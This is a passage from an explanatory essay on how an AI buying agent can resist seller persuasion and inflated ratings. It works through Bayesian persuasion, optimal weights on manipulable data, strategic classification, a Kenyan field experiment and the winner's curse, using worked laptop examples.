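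Without a test, the agent never buys. If the test perfectly separates good laptops from bad ones, the agent buys 30% of the time. The seller can sell more by dimming the screen until some bad laptops pass too. Out of every 100 laptops, the seller's best test passes all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A laptop that passes is 50% likely to be good, and the agent buys 60% of the time.

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants although the judge knows that 70% are innocent. A test can change a rational agent's beliefs in any way that keeps their average equal to the prior belief, here $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Under the seller's best test, a pass raises the agent's belief just far enough for a purchase, and only bad laptops fail, so every good laptop sells.

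The user ends up with as many bad laptops as good ones, even though nobody lied and the agent reasoned perfectly. The user's average gain is zero, the same as if the agent had ignored the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same for product trials. After the seller's best trial, some customers are certain the product is not for them and the rest are barely willing to buy, so the seller gets the whole benefit of the information.

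The calculation requires the agent to know how the seller ran the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic when a trial is registered in advance, as in medicine, or when customers can try the product themselves. If a laptop seller publishes a battery life of "18 hours" without the screen brightness used in the test, the agent can infer much less from the result.

A seller that can sign a binding contract may not need a test. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that enforceable payment commitments can make messages that are otherwise free to send as profitable for the sender as a test it designs itself. Such a contract makes the seller's claims more believable, but the user may still gain nothing from them.

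### Raising the bar

Now suppose the agent commits in advance to buy only if its belief reaches a bar $t$, which is at least 0.5. The seller's best test still passes every good laptop, but only enough bad ones to leave the belief at exactly $t$. A share $0.3/t$ of laptops pass. Each purchase is worth $t-(1-t) = 2t-1$ on average, so the user's gain is

$$\frac{0.3}{t}\,(2t-1) = 0.6 - \frac{0.3}{t}.$$

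| Bar | Bad laptops that pass | Laptops bought | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 29% | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33% | 0.27 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0% | 30% | 0.3 |

A stricter bar works because the seller would rather sell fewer laptops than none. At a bar of 0.75, the seller sells nothing with the old test but can still sell 40% of the time with a more informative one. If the agent demands certainty, the user gains as much as if the agent could see each laptop's quality directly. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention this extreme case in a footnote, noting that a receiver can force full disclosure by committing to the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains.

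Commitment added nothing when the seller only decided whether to show existing evidence, but it matters here because the seller creates the evidence in response to the agent's rule. People seem to understand this, as senders in laboratory experiments summarised by Frechette (2017) gave more information when the receiver was more demanding.

An agent that buys repeatedly from one large seller could also use a quota. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that quota rules are optimal for a receiver that commits to a rule before a partly aligned sender designs the information. If the agent will buy exactly 30% of the laptops it is offered, a lenient test can't increase sales. A seller with even a slight preference for satisfied customers would then fill the quota with its good laptops.

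### Where a stricter bar fails

A strict bar backfires when sellers can't run a test accurate enough to meet it. Suppose the only available test passes every good laptop and 20 of the 70 bad ones, so a laptop that passes is 60% likely to be good. An agent that requires 75% never buys and gains nothing, while one that requires 60% gains 0.1. Now suppose some sellers can also run a perfect test. An agent that demands certainty gains 0.3 from those sellers and nothing from the rest, while one that requires 60% gains 0.1 from every seller. Demanding certainty is therefore better only if more than a third of sellers can run the perfect test.

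Corrupt laboratories also limit how much certainty an agent can demand. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a setting in which an interested party can sometimes replace a report with its own. Suppose a seller can turn one failed result in ten into a pass. Even with a perfect test, seven of the 70 bad laptops then pass alongside the 30 good ones, so a pass never raises the agent's belief that a laptop is good above 81%, and an agent that demanded certainty would buy nothing.

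Secretly repeating a test causes a similar problem. Suppose a bad laptop has a three-in-seven chance of passing the lenient test, and the seller secretly repeats any failed test once. Bad laptops then pass 67% of the time, so a laptop that passes has only a 39% chance of being good. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that when a sender may have run several experiments, a good result from any one of them must be stronger evidence to persuade the receiver. Here, a single run must let through no more than about 24% of bad laptops for a pass to justify buying.

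Sellers also have to believe that the agent will keep to its bar. Once a laptop has passed a test that makes it 60% likely to be good, buying it has an expected gain of 0.2, so the agent has a reason to buy even if its bar is 75%. A seller that expects the agent to give in has no reason to make its test more informative. If the agent keeps to its bar, it buys nothing until sellers learn that it won't give in. *Information Bargaining* (2025) suggests that a temporary refusal to cooperate can teach a sender this and make it reveal more later.

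An agent with few users may have no effect on the tests sellers choose. Suppose a seller uses one test for all its customers, some of whom buy only if they are certain the product is good, while the others buy if the probability is at least 0.5. The lenient test sells to 60% of the less strict customers and the perfect test sells to 30% of all customers, so the seller switches to the perfect test only if more than half of its customers are strict. If the strict customers had a bar of 0.75 instead, they would need to be only a third of all customers to make the seller switch to a stricter test. A new buying agent might therefore have more influence if it uses a moderate bar that other agents already use.

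Finally, testing costs money. Suppose any test costs the seller 40% of its profit on a sale. If the bar is 0.75, the seller makes a sale 40% of the time and just breaks even, so it won't test if the bar is any higher. The agent does best by setting the bar at or just below 0.75, which gains the user about 0.2.

Sharper tests usually cost more. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) model a test's cost as proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Suppose removing one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss, costs half the profit on a sale. If the agent demands certainty that a laptop is good, the seller saves money by using a test that only about 7% of laptops pass, although 30% are good. The user's gain drops to 0.07. If the agent requires only a 0.75 probability that a laptop is good, a third of laptops pass and the gain is 0.17.

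### Sellers who compete on tests

Competition can lead sellers to use stricter tests even when the agent commits to nothing. Suppose two sellers each have a laptop with a 30% chance of being good, and the agent buys the one that looks better, provided it is at least 50% likely to be good. If both sellers use the most lenient test that meets this threshold, and the agent chooses at random when both laptops pass, each seller makes a sale 42% of the time. A seller that makes its test slightly stricter makes a sale every time its laptop passes, which is almost 60% of the time. Its rival then has the same reason to make its own test slightly stricter still.

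With two sellers, this process stops short of perfect tests. If one seller's test is perfect, its rival sells more with a lenient test, because the first seller's laptop fails 70% of the time. But with five sellers in this example, perfect tests are an equilibrium, and the agent finds a good laptop whenever at least one of the five is good, which is 83% of the time. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) also finds, in a general model with similar sellers, that each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows, with full disclosure in the limit of infinitely many.

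Searching takes the agent a little effort, which can strengthen competition between sellers. Au and Whitmeyer's *Attraction versus Persuasion*, a 2018 working paper published in 2023, finds that in its model this slight effort raises the information sellers provide to the level of perfect competition. The agent chooses carefully which seller to visit, so sellers compete by offering visits that will reveal more. This depends on the agent knowing before a visit how informative it will be. A marketplace could help by showing in its search results which listings have a full-brightness battery test.

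More sellers don't always mean more information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect can go either way, depending on which tests each seller can run. It gives the exact condition under which competing sellers never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their interests. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that competition tends to increase information if every seller can run any test, including one whose results are correlated with a rival's. Laptop makers may be far from having that freedom if they all rely on the same lenient video-playback test.

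In an experiment by Wu and Ye (2021), two senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender. The single senders used noisy tests, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. But having more than one seller helps the buyer in this way only if the sellers have to compete for the agent's choice. A seller on page 40 gains nothing from a perfect test if the agent stops at the first page, as steered agents did in CAVEAT's large catalogue.

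### Making purchases costly on purpose

An agent that can't commit directly to a minimum standard for buying could make itself harder to persuade by adding a downside to buying. In *Resisting persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2021) study receivers who do this before the sender designs its test. Their 2017 working paper describes a regulator who publicly promises to refuse a tax break and so will lose credibility by granting it. For a buying agent, the downside could be that the user has to spend ten minutes approving a purchase.

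A fixed cost per purchase makes the seller offer a more informative test. With a cost of 0.5, the agent needs a belief of at least 0.75 before buying is worthwhile, so the seller provides a test that can raise the belief to 0.75. But the agent pays 0.5 each time it buys, which cancels the whole benefit of the better test.

An unpredictable cost works better. Suppose a coin toss after the seller has chosen its test decides whether buying costs nothing or costs 1. With the lenient test, the seller makes a sale 60% of the time when buying is free and never when it costs 1, or 30% of the time overall. A perfect test also produces a sale 30% of the time, because the agent will buy a certainly good laptop at either cost. The seller is therefore indifferent between the two tests, and Tsakas and colleagues assume that an indifferent sender (here the seller) picks the test the receiver (the agent)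 prefers. So the agent gets perfect information and pays the cost on only half of its purchases.

| What the agent does | Test the seller provides | User's average gain, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no cost | Barely persuasive | 0 |
| Adds a fixed cost of 0.5 | Sharper | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between a cost of 0 and 1 | Perfect | 0.15 |
| Uses the best random cost | Perfect | 0.225 |
| Commits to buy only at certainty | Perfect | 0.3 |

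The best random cost is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In this model, having to approve an unpredictable selection of purchases helps the user, but having to approve every purchase does not. Software that can hold itself to a fixed bar should do that instead, since it gets the same perfect test without the added cost. It could even relax the bar to 0.5 for almost half its purchases, chosen at random, as long as sellers can't predict which ones.

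## How much weight to give data that sellers can inflate

When sellers can inflate data such as star ratings, a buying agent can take the data at face value, ignore it, or give it partial weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) calculate the best partial weight, given that sellers inflate the data more when the agent relies on it more.

### How weight turns into inflation

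Suppose every laptop has a true quality $\eta$ (eta), the score it would get from honest reviews. True quality averages 70 points and has a standard deviation of 10. The agent sees only a displayed score $x$, which the seller may have raised, and estimates quality as

$$\text{estimate} = 70 + \beta\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average displayed score and $\beta$ is the weight. At $\beta = 1$ the agent takes differences between scores at face value, and at $\beta = 0$ it ignores them. Subtracting $\bar{x}$ removes the average inflation, so only differences between sellers can mislead the agent.

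Suppose also that a seller's income rises in proportion to the agent's estimate, perhaps because the same software shops for thousands of users and sends more of them to laptops with higher estimates. Adding $b$ points to the displayed score then earns the seller $\beta b$. It costs $b^2/(2m\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ (gamma) is the seller's gaming ability and $m$ measures how easily any seller can inflate this kind of data. The seller gains most by adding $b = m\beta\gamma$ points, so the agent sees

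$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

Doubling the weight doubles the inflation. If half of sellers add 5 points at full weight and the other half add 25, the standard deviation of inflation is 10 points. Manipulability is this spread divided by the spread of true quality:

$$k = \frac{m\,\sigma_\gamma}{\sigma_\eta} = \frac{10}{10} = 1.$$

When a buying agent gives sellers' scores full weight, a laptop with a true quality of 76 from a cautious seller displays 81, and one with a true quality of 60 from an aggressive seller displays 85. At half weight, the sellers add only 2.5 and 12.5 points, so the better laptop leads 78.5 to 72.5.

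A lower weight also has a cost. The agent's estimate moves only a fraction $\beta$ of the way from the average towards a laptop's true quality, so it underestimates good laptops and overestimates bad ones. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the average squared error, divided by the variance of true quality, is

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from giving the scores less than full weight. The second is the error from the seller's inflation. It contains $\beta^4$ because the seller inflates in proportion to $\beta$, the agent multiplies that inflation by $\beta$, and the loss squares the product. A loss of 0 means perfect estimates. An agent that ignores the scores and values every laptop at 70 has a loss of 1.

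### Three ways to set the weight

| Rule at $k = 1$ | Weight | Loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: use the weight that suited honest data | 1 | 1 | 10.0 points |
| Re-fitted: keep updating the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 | 5.6 points |
| Committed: choose the weight that is best after sellers respond | 0.59 | 0.29 | 5.4 points |

The naive developer studies scores from before sellers had any reason to inflate them, finds that they match true quality exactly, and sets their weight at 1. Sellers then inflate the scores, and the agent does no better than if it had ignored them.

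A developer who notices the problem can compare the new scores with how good the laptops turned out to be and estimate a new weight. Half of the variance in the scores now comes from inflation, so the best weight for those data is 0.5. Sellers then inflate less, which makes the next estimate 0.8, and the one after that 0.61. The weights eventually settle at 0.68, where

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+k^2\beta^2}.$$

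The committed rule instead minimises $L(\beta)$ directly, taking the sellers' response into account. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2k^2\beta^3 + \beta = 1$, so the weight is 0.59.

Most of the improvement comes from abandoning the naive rule. Commitment lowers the squared error by only another 9%, and no other value of $k$ makes this reduction noticeably larger as long as gaming ability is unrelated to quality. But commitment also avoids a problem with re-fitting, which doesn't settle in this model once $k$ exceeds 2. At $k = 3$, the developer ends up alternating between weights of 0.87 and 0.13, with losses of 5.24 and 0.76, while a constant weight of one third has a loss of 0.56.

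Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, show how repeated retraining can mislead a developer. They simulated a rule based on three kinds of behaviour, with numbers chosen so that manipulation would matter a lot. A standard regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people changed their behaviour in response to the rule. With repeated retraining, the error moved between roughly 1,500 and 4,200, although each new rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it. A rule designed to account for people's responses in advance had an error of about 7.

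### Why the best weight is below the one the data suggest

The re-fitted weight is by definition the most accurate one for the scores that sellers currently display. Accuracy changes very little near its maximum, so lowering the weight slightly barely reduces it. The lower weight also makes every seller inflate less, which improves the scores straight away.

In the example, cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces the loss by 0.0064 because the scores improve, and increases it by only 0.0004 because the agent uses them less. If the cut is five times as large, the reduction is also five times as large, at 0.032, but the increase is 24 times as large, at 0.009. Economists call the reduction a first-order effect and the increase a second-order effect. As the weight falls, each further cut adds more to the loss, and once the weight reaches 0.59, cutting it further no longer helps.

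The same reasoning explains why the committed rule is hard to keep. Once sellers have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their scores gives a weight of 0.74. Switching would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26, but only until sellers adjusted, and repeated re-fitting would then bring the weight back to 0.68. As with a strict bar for tests, the rule works only if sellers believe the agent will keep to it.

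A developer whose agent has many users should therefore set the weight below the one that best fits its latest data. A small agent would gain little by doing this, because sellers respond to the market as a whole. Frankel and Kartik similarly point out that a bank in a competitive market only puts itself at a disadvantage if it deliberately underuses credit data. If the large buying agents all kept their weight at 0.59, a small one would do best with a weight of 0.74 and would benefit from the others' restraint without matching it.

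### The weight shrinks but never reaches zero

| Manipulability $k$ | Naive loss | Re-fitted weight and loss | Committed weight and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85, loss 0.15 | 0.77, loss 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68, loss 0.32 | 0.59, loss 0.29 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.40, loss 0.60 | 0.33, loss 0.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20, loss 0.80 | 0.16, loss 0.77 |

When $k$ is 3 or more, the re-fitted weights in the table still exist, but a developer who retrains step by step would get weights that cycle around them.

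Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always above zero and that it tends to zero as $k$ grows. When the weight is zero, sellers don't inflate their scores. A tiny weight then adds a little accurate information and an even smaller distortion from inflation. Even at $k = 10$, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.82. The result assumes that sellers inflate in proportion to the weight, and it may not hold under other assumptions.

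The best weight falls slowly as the data becomes more manipulable. For large $k$, it is roughly $(2k^2)^{-1/3}$, so making the data eight times as manipulable cuts the weight to about a quarter. The naive loss grows with $k^2$, which makes underestimating manipulability much worse than overestimating it. An agent that believes $k$ is 1 when it is 3 uses a weight of 0.59 and has a loss of about 1.26, more than if it had ignored the scores. The opposite mistake gives a loss of about 0.46.

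AI writing tools could raise or lower $k$. They make inflation easier for every seller, which raises $m$, but they may help the least skilled sellers most and so narrow the differences in gaming ability. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) tested advice from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for people who wanted a higher score from an algorithm. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response, although the models had no access to the exact scoring formula. Sellers with no technical skill may therefore soon inflate their data as well as experts do.

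### Which sellers inflate the most

If all sellers are equally able to game the data, $k$ is zero and the agent loses nothing, but the sellers still waste money inflating their data. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues, notes that people can spend a great deal on manipulation that leaves predictions just as accurate.

This result doesn't hold when scores have a ceiling. If every seller adds half a star and ratings stop at five, every laptop that deserves 4.5 stars or more shows five. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that underweighting the data helps in this case too, even when all sellers are equally able to game it.

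Gaming ability may also go with quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product, which would make the correlation $\rho$ (rho) negative. It would be positive if the makers of good laptops also had the largest marketing budgets, much as better products earned more per sale in Affonso's simulation. The loss becomes

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4 - 2\rho k\,\beta^2(1-\beta).$$

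A positive correlation between a laptop's quality and its seller's inflation reduces the loss. A weight below 1 makes the agent underestimate good laptops, and their sellers' extra inflation pushes the estimates back up.

The offset is largest at a weight of two thirds, where $\beta^2(1-\beta)$ peaks. A positive correlation therefore moves the best weight towards two thirds, and a negative one moves it away. At $k = 3/4$ the best weight is already two thirds, so correlation doesn't change it.

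| Best weight | $\rho = -0.5$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| $k = 0.75$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

An agent that suspects sellers of bad laptops inflate their scores the most should give the displayed scores less weight only if manipulability is above 3/4. Below 3/4, it should give them more weight, because the displayed scores make good and bad laptops look more alike than they are.

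Commitment matters far more when the correlation is strongly negative. In an extreme case from Frankel and Kartik, the worst sellers almost always inflate the most, and $k$ is just above 1/4. A weight of 2 is then nearly perfect, because inflation halves the differences between displayed scores and the agent doubles them back to their original size. But the only weight that re-fitting would leave unchanged is close to 4. At that weight, inflation makes all laptops look almost the same, so the agent learns almost nothing.

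### Spreading weight over several signals

An agent usually has more than one kind of data. Suppose it sees two inflatable scores that both reflect true quality, each with $k = 1$, and that a seller's skill at inflating one is unrelated to its skill at inflating the other. The loss is then

$$(1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2 + k_1^2\beta_1^4 + k_2^2\beta_2^4.$$

With two scores, the best weight on each is 0.42, and the loss falls to 0.09, from 0.29 with one score. Sellers inflate each score less because it counts for less, and the remaining distortions partly cancel. If the same sellers are equally good at inflating both scores, the distortions don't cancel, but the loss still falls to 0.14.

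Even a very manipulable second score is worth using. If its $k$ is 3, the best weights are 0.50 on the first score and 0.24 on the second, with a loss of 0.16. An agent that used only the first, safer score would have a loss of 0.29.

Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary that combines several features of a seller into one score, which is all the decision maker sees. The best score underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others so that it is still right on average. Ball finds that the decision maker prefers this score to seeing every feature, because the single score eases the commitment problem.

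For example, suppose the agent has a rating that sellers can inflate, with $k = 1$, and an independent test whose random error is as large as the spread of true quality.

| What the agent sees and does | Weight on the rating | Weight on the test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both and re-fits | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Sees only the best combined score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Sees both and commits | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

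The combined score gives the agent most of the benefit of committing to fixed weights, without relying on it to stick to them. If the agent could see both the rating and the test result, it would put a weight of 0.65 on the rating and 0.18 on the test. Since it sees only the total, it can't reweight them, and its best option is to use the score as given. This would not work with a rating alone, because an agent could easily undo any fixed discount on a single number.

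### Pass marks and noisy tests

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, a name taken from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. The decision is usually yes or no, and people change their data to get the answer they want. Björkegren and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but that an efficient method exists for certain kinds of manipulation costs.

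When the agent relies on a single score, the natural response to inflation is to raise the pass mark. Suppose laptops' true scores range evenly from 50 to 90 and the agent wants every laptop with a true score of at least 70. If any seller will inflate a score by up to 15 points to make a sale, the agent can set the mark at 85. Every laptop it wants will then pass, and no others will. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) notes that in a setting like this the decision maker only ever wants a mark above the true standard, since a mark below it can only hurt.

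This perfect result again depends on all sellers being equally able to inflate their scores. Suppose half of sellers are cautious and would add up to 5 points for a sale, while the other half are aggressive and would add up to 25. No pass mark then gets the error rate below 25%. A mark of 75 gives the right results for the cautious sellers but passes every laptop from the aggressive ones, while a mark of 95 gives the right results for the aggressive sellers but rejects every laptop from the cautious ones.

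The agent can do better by making its decision partly random. Suppose its chance of buying rises steadily from 0% at a displayed score of 57.5 to 100% at 82.5, which is four percentage points per point of score. An extra point then brings a seller an expected benefit of 4% of the value of a sale. If every extra point costs a seller the same amount, that amount is 4% of the value of a sale for an aggressive seller and 20% for a cautious one. Neither gains by inflating, so the displayed scores match the true ones. The agent sometimes buys a laptop that deserves 65 and rejects one that deserves 75, but it makes the wrong decision only about 16% of the time.

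Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study such noisy tests, and Frankel and Kartik cite an earlier version of that work on the benefits of noise when those being tested can manipulate the test. Noise acts like a lower weight here, since both reduce what a seller gains from one more point. With either one, the agent is still tempted, once the scores are honest, to buy exactly the laptops that display 70 or more.

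### A field experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and some borrowers learn which behaviour raises their limit. The researchers couldn't legally lend money, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them.

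The researchers first had to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as about 12 US cents for every incoming call. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

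In the final stage, the app offered up to about $10 to anyone whose phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomised whether each participant was paid by a standard rule, built on the assumption that behaviour would stay the same, or a robust rule, built to account for manipulation. They also randomised whether participants saw the formula. The table gives the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the traits the app tried to guess.

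| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, in weeks with flat payments | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentives, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentives, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly less accurate on normal behaviour, as expected from a rule that deliberately underuses some data. Showing participants the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. When participants saw the robust rule's formula, its error was 9.3% higher than the standard rule's with the formula hidden, but 11% lower than the standard rule's with the formula shown. That 11% advantage was statistically significant for all traits combined, but not for income alone.

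For income, the robust rule kept 87% of the standard rule's weight on outgoing calls but only 27% of its weight on outgoing texts, which are much easier to manipulate. It dropped incoming texts and used evening texts instead. The researchers also simulated simply excluding the most manipulable behaviours. This made the rules harder to game but discarded useful information, and it did worse than the robust approach.

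The experiment supports discounting data by how easily people can inflate them, but the model overestimated the damage. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule under disclosure, and the actual error was $4.64. Participants had about a week to respond to each formula, with little money at stake. Sellers who can study a buying agent for months have more to gain, so they may come closer to the model's prediction. Phone use was also a poor guide to these traits to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the differences in income, whereas genuine reviews are probably a better guide to laptops.

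A developer could copy the method by giving ratings different weights in randomly chosen product categories and measuring how much each seller's ratings rise. Asking people how easy each signal is to inflate would be cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict the manipulation in their experiment, and the answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations in their 2026 appendix, a rule based on these guesses achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, though none of it for intelligence.

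### What the model leaves out

Frankel and Kartik restrict the agent to linear rules, in which every extra point counts the same. A more flexible rule might do better, for instance by giving less weight to suspiciously high ratings, but flexibility alone can't recover all the information lost to inflation. Ball proves that if gaming ability varies independently enough across the signals, a decision maker who can't commit to a rule in advance can't learn the full truth in any equilibrium, linear or not. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* gives a reason to keep the rule simple. It shows that when a decision maker knows only some of the ways people can manipulate their data, under mild conditions some linear rule does as well in the worst case as any other rule.

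The model also treats all inflation as useless to the user. But a seller might raise its rating by answering complaints faster or packing laptops more carefully. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight can be higher than the re-fitted one if the decision maker places enough value on such effort or the ability behind it. An agent should therefore discount a rating less if sellers improve it mostly through better service than if they mostly buy reviews.

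The loss formula also leaves out prices. A seller with $20 to spend on each laptop can refund it to buyers who leave five stars or cut the price by $20. Giving ratings less weight makes the price cut more attractive to the seller, which would benefit users, but the formula does not count that benefit. A seller whose inflated rating wins it more customers may also raise its price, in which case the user overpays for the laptop as well as overestimating its quality.

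## Picking one winner from many inflated listings

Accurate quality estimates help the user only if they lead the agent to a better laptop. Suppose one laptop displays a score of 81 and another 85, and the agent knows nothing else about them. The agent prefers the second at any positive weight, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a system picks the highest-scoring candidate, the result depends only on how the scores rank. A lower weight doesn't discourage inflation here either, since a seller still wins by displaying one point more than its rivals.

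Discounting changes the choice only when the score is weighed against something else, such as price. If the user would pay $10 for each point of quality, the laptop that scores 85 is worth $40 more than the other at full weight and $20 more at half weight. If it costs $30 more, the agent buys it at full weight but buys the other laptop at half weight.

Choosing the best option and accurately estimating its value are therefore different goals. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies firms that test several versions of something and adopt the best performer. A firm's loss from adopting the wrong version depends only on which version it picks. In the paper's simulations, choosing by uncorrected averages worked best whenever the versions really differed, even though those averages often overstated how good the winner was.

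### The optimiser's curse

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth, which economists call the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest averages about 2.

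The expected disappointment shrinks only slowly as the true values of the options grow further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures from 2007, when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.54, although the picker finds the best option 73% of the time.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers options of varying quality. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the displayed scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and $\kappa_K$ the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. If quality and error are both normal and independent, then on average

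$$\text{winner's true quality} = h^2\sigma\kappa_K, \qquad \text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa_K,$$

with quality measured from the average product.

Suppose laptops' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and sellers' inflation has a standard deviation of 2. With ten listings, the top score is on average 3.44 above the mean, but the laptop with that score is only 0.69 better than average. With 1,000 listings, the top score is on average 7.25 above the mean and the laptop is 1.45 better. A longer list gives the user a better laptop on average, but the agent also overrates it by more.

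Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. When the models chose which version to keep using 16 test questions, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief, which pulls high estimates down. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out that this usually doesn't change the choice. If the ten scores above are equally reliable, the agent cuts each to a fifth and still picks the same laptop, but it no longer pays a premium for 3.44 points of quality when it expects only 0.69.

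The remedy also needs a good model of the errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model is accurate on average but badly overrates options unlike those in its data. A system that picks the highest estimate tends to choose those options. A buying agent might similarly overrate an unusual laptop because it has seen few like it.

### Ten laptops and two signals

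Now suppose the agent also has an independent test of each of the ten laptops, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. It adds the test result to $w$ times the seller's score and buys the laptop with the highest total. The winner's average quality is

$$1.54 \times \frac{1+w}{\sqrt{(1+w)^2 + 4w^2 + 1}}.$$

The fraction is the correlation between the total and true quality, and 1.54 is the average quality of the best of ten laptops.

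| How the agent picks | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| Seller scores only | 0.69 |
| Both signals, with equal weights | 1.03 |
| Tests only | 1.09 |
| Both signals, with the seller score at a quarter of the test's weight | 1.15 |
| By true quality, if the agent could see it | 1.54 |

The best weight for the seller score is a quarter of the test's weight, because the variance of the inflation is four times that of the test error. If the seller score gets more than two thirds of the test's weight, the agent does worse than if it ignored seller scores. Even the best weight improves on the tests alone by only about 5%. The example also assumes that inflation doesn't depend on the weight, although in practice sellers may inflate more as the weight rises.

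Many laptops have no independent test. If the agent has only a test result, its best estimate of a laptop's quality is half that result; if it has only a seller score, its best estimate is a fifth of that score. A laptop with a test result of 1.5 therefore has an estimated quality of 0.75, while an untested one with a seller score of 3.5 has an estimated quality of 0.70. An agent that took both figures at face value would wrongly choose the untested one.

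### When a few sellers inflate enormously

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Inflation may instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common and the largest can far exceed all the others.

Suppose a laptop has a displayed score of 10. It could be an average laptop with 10 points of inflation, or a laptop one point better with 9. If inflation is normal with a standard deviation of 2, 9 points of inflation is about 11 times as likely as 10, so the score is strong evidence for the better laptop. If the likelihood instead falls with the 3.5th power of the inflation, 9 points is only 1.4 times as likely as 10. At a displayed score of 100, 99 points of inflation is only 1.04 times as likely as 100, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

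This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives options no better than average if the error is independent of true value and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than true value. If the error instead has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when true value is bounded and the error follows a power law, being more selective first raises the true value of the selected options and then lowers it.

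In the laptop example, suppose the agent has only seller scores. Quality and ordinary inflation are as before, but each seller also has a 2% chance of adding another 100 to 1,000 points, regardless of its laptop's quality. The last column gives the results when the agent treats every score above 3 as equal and picks at random among them.

| Listings compared | Winner's quality, ordinary inflation | With 2% extreme inflation | With 2% extreme inflation and scores capped at 3 |
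|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

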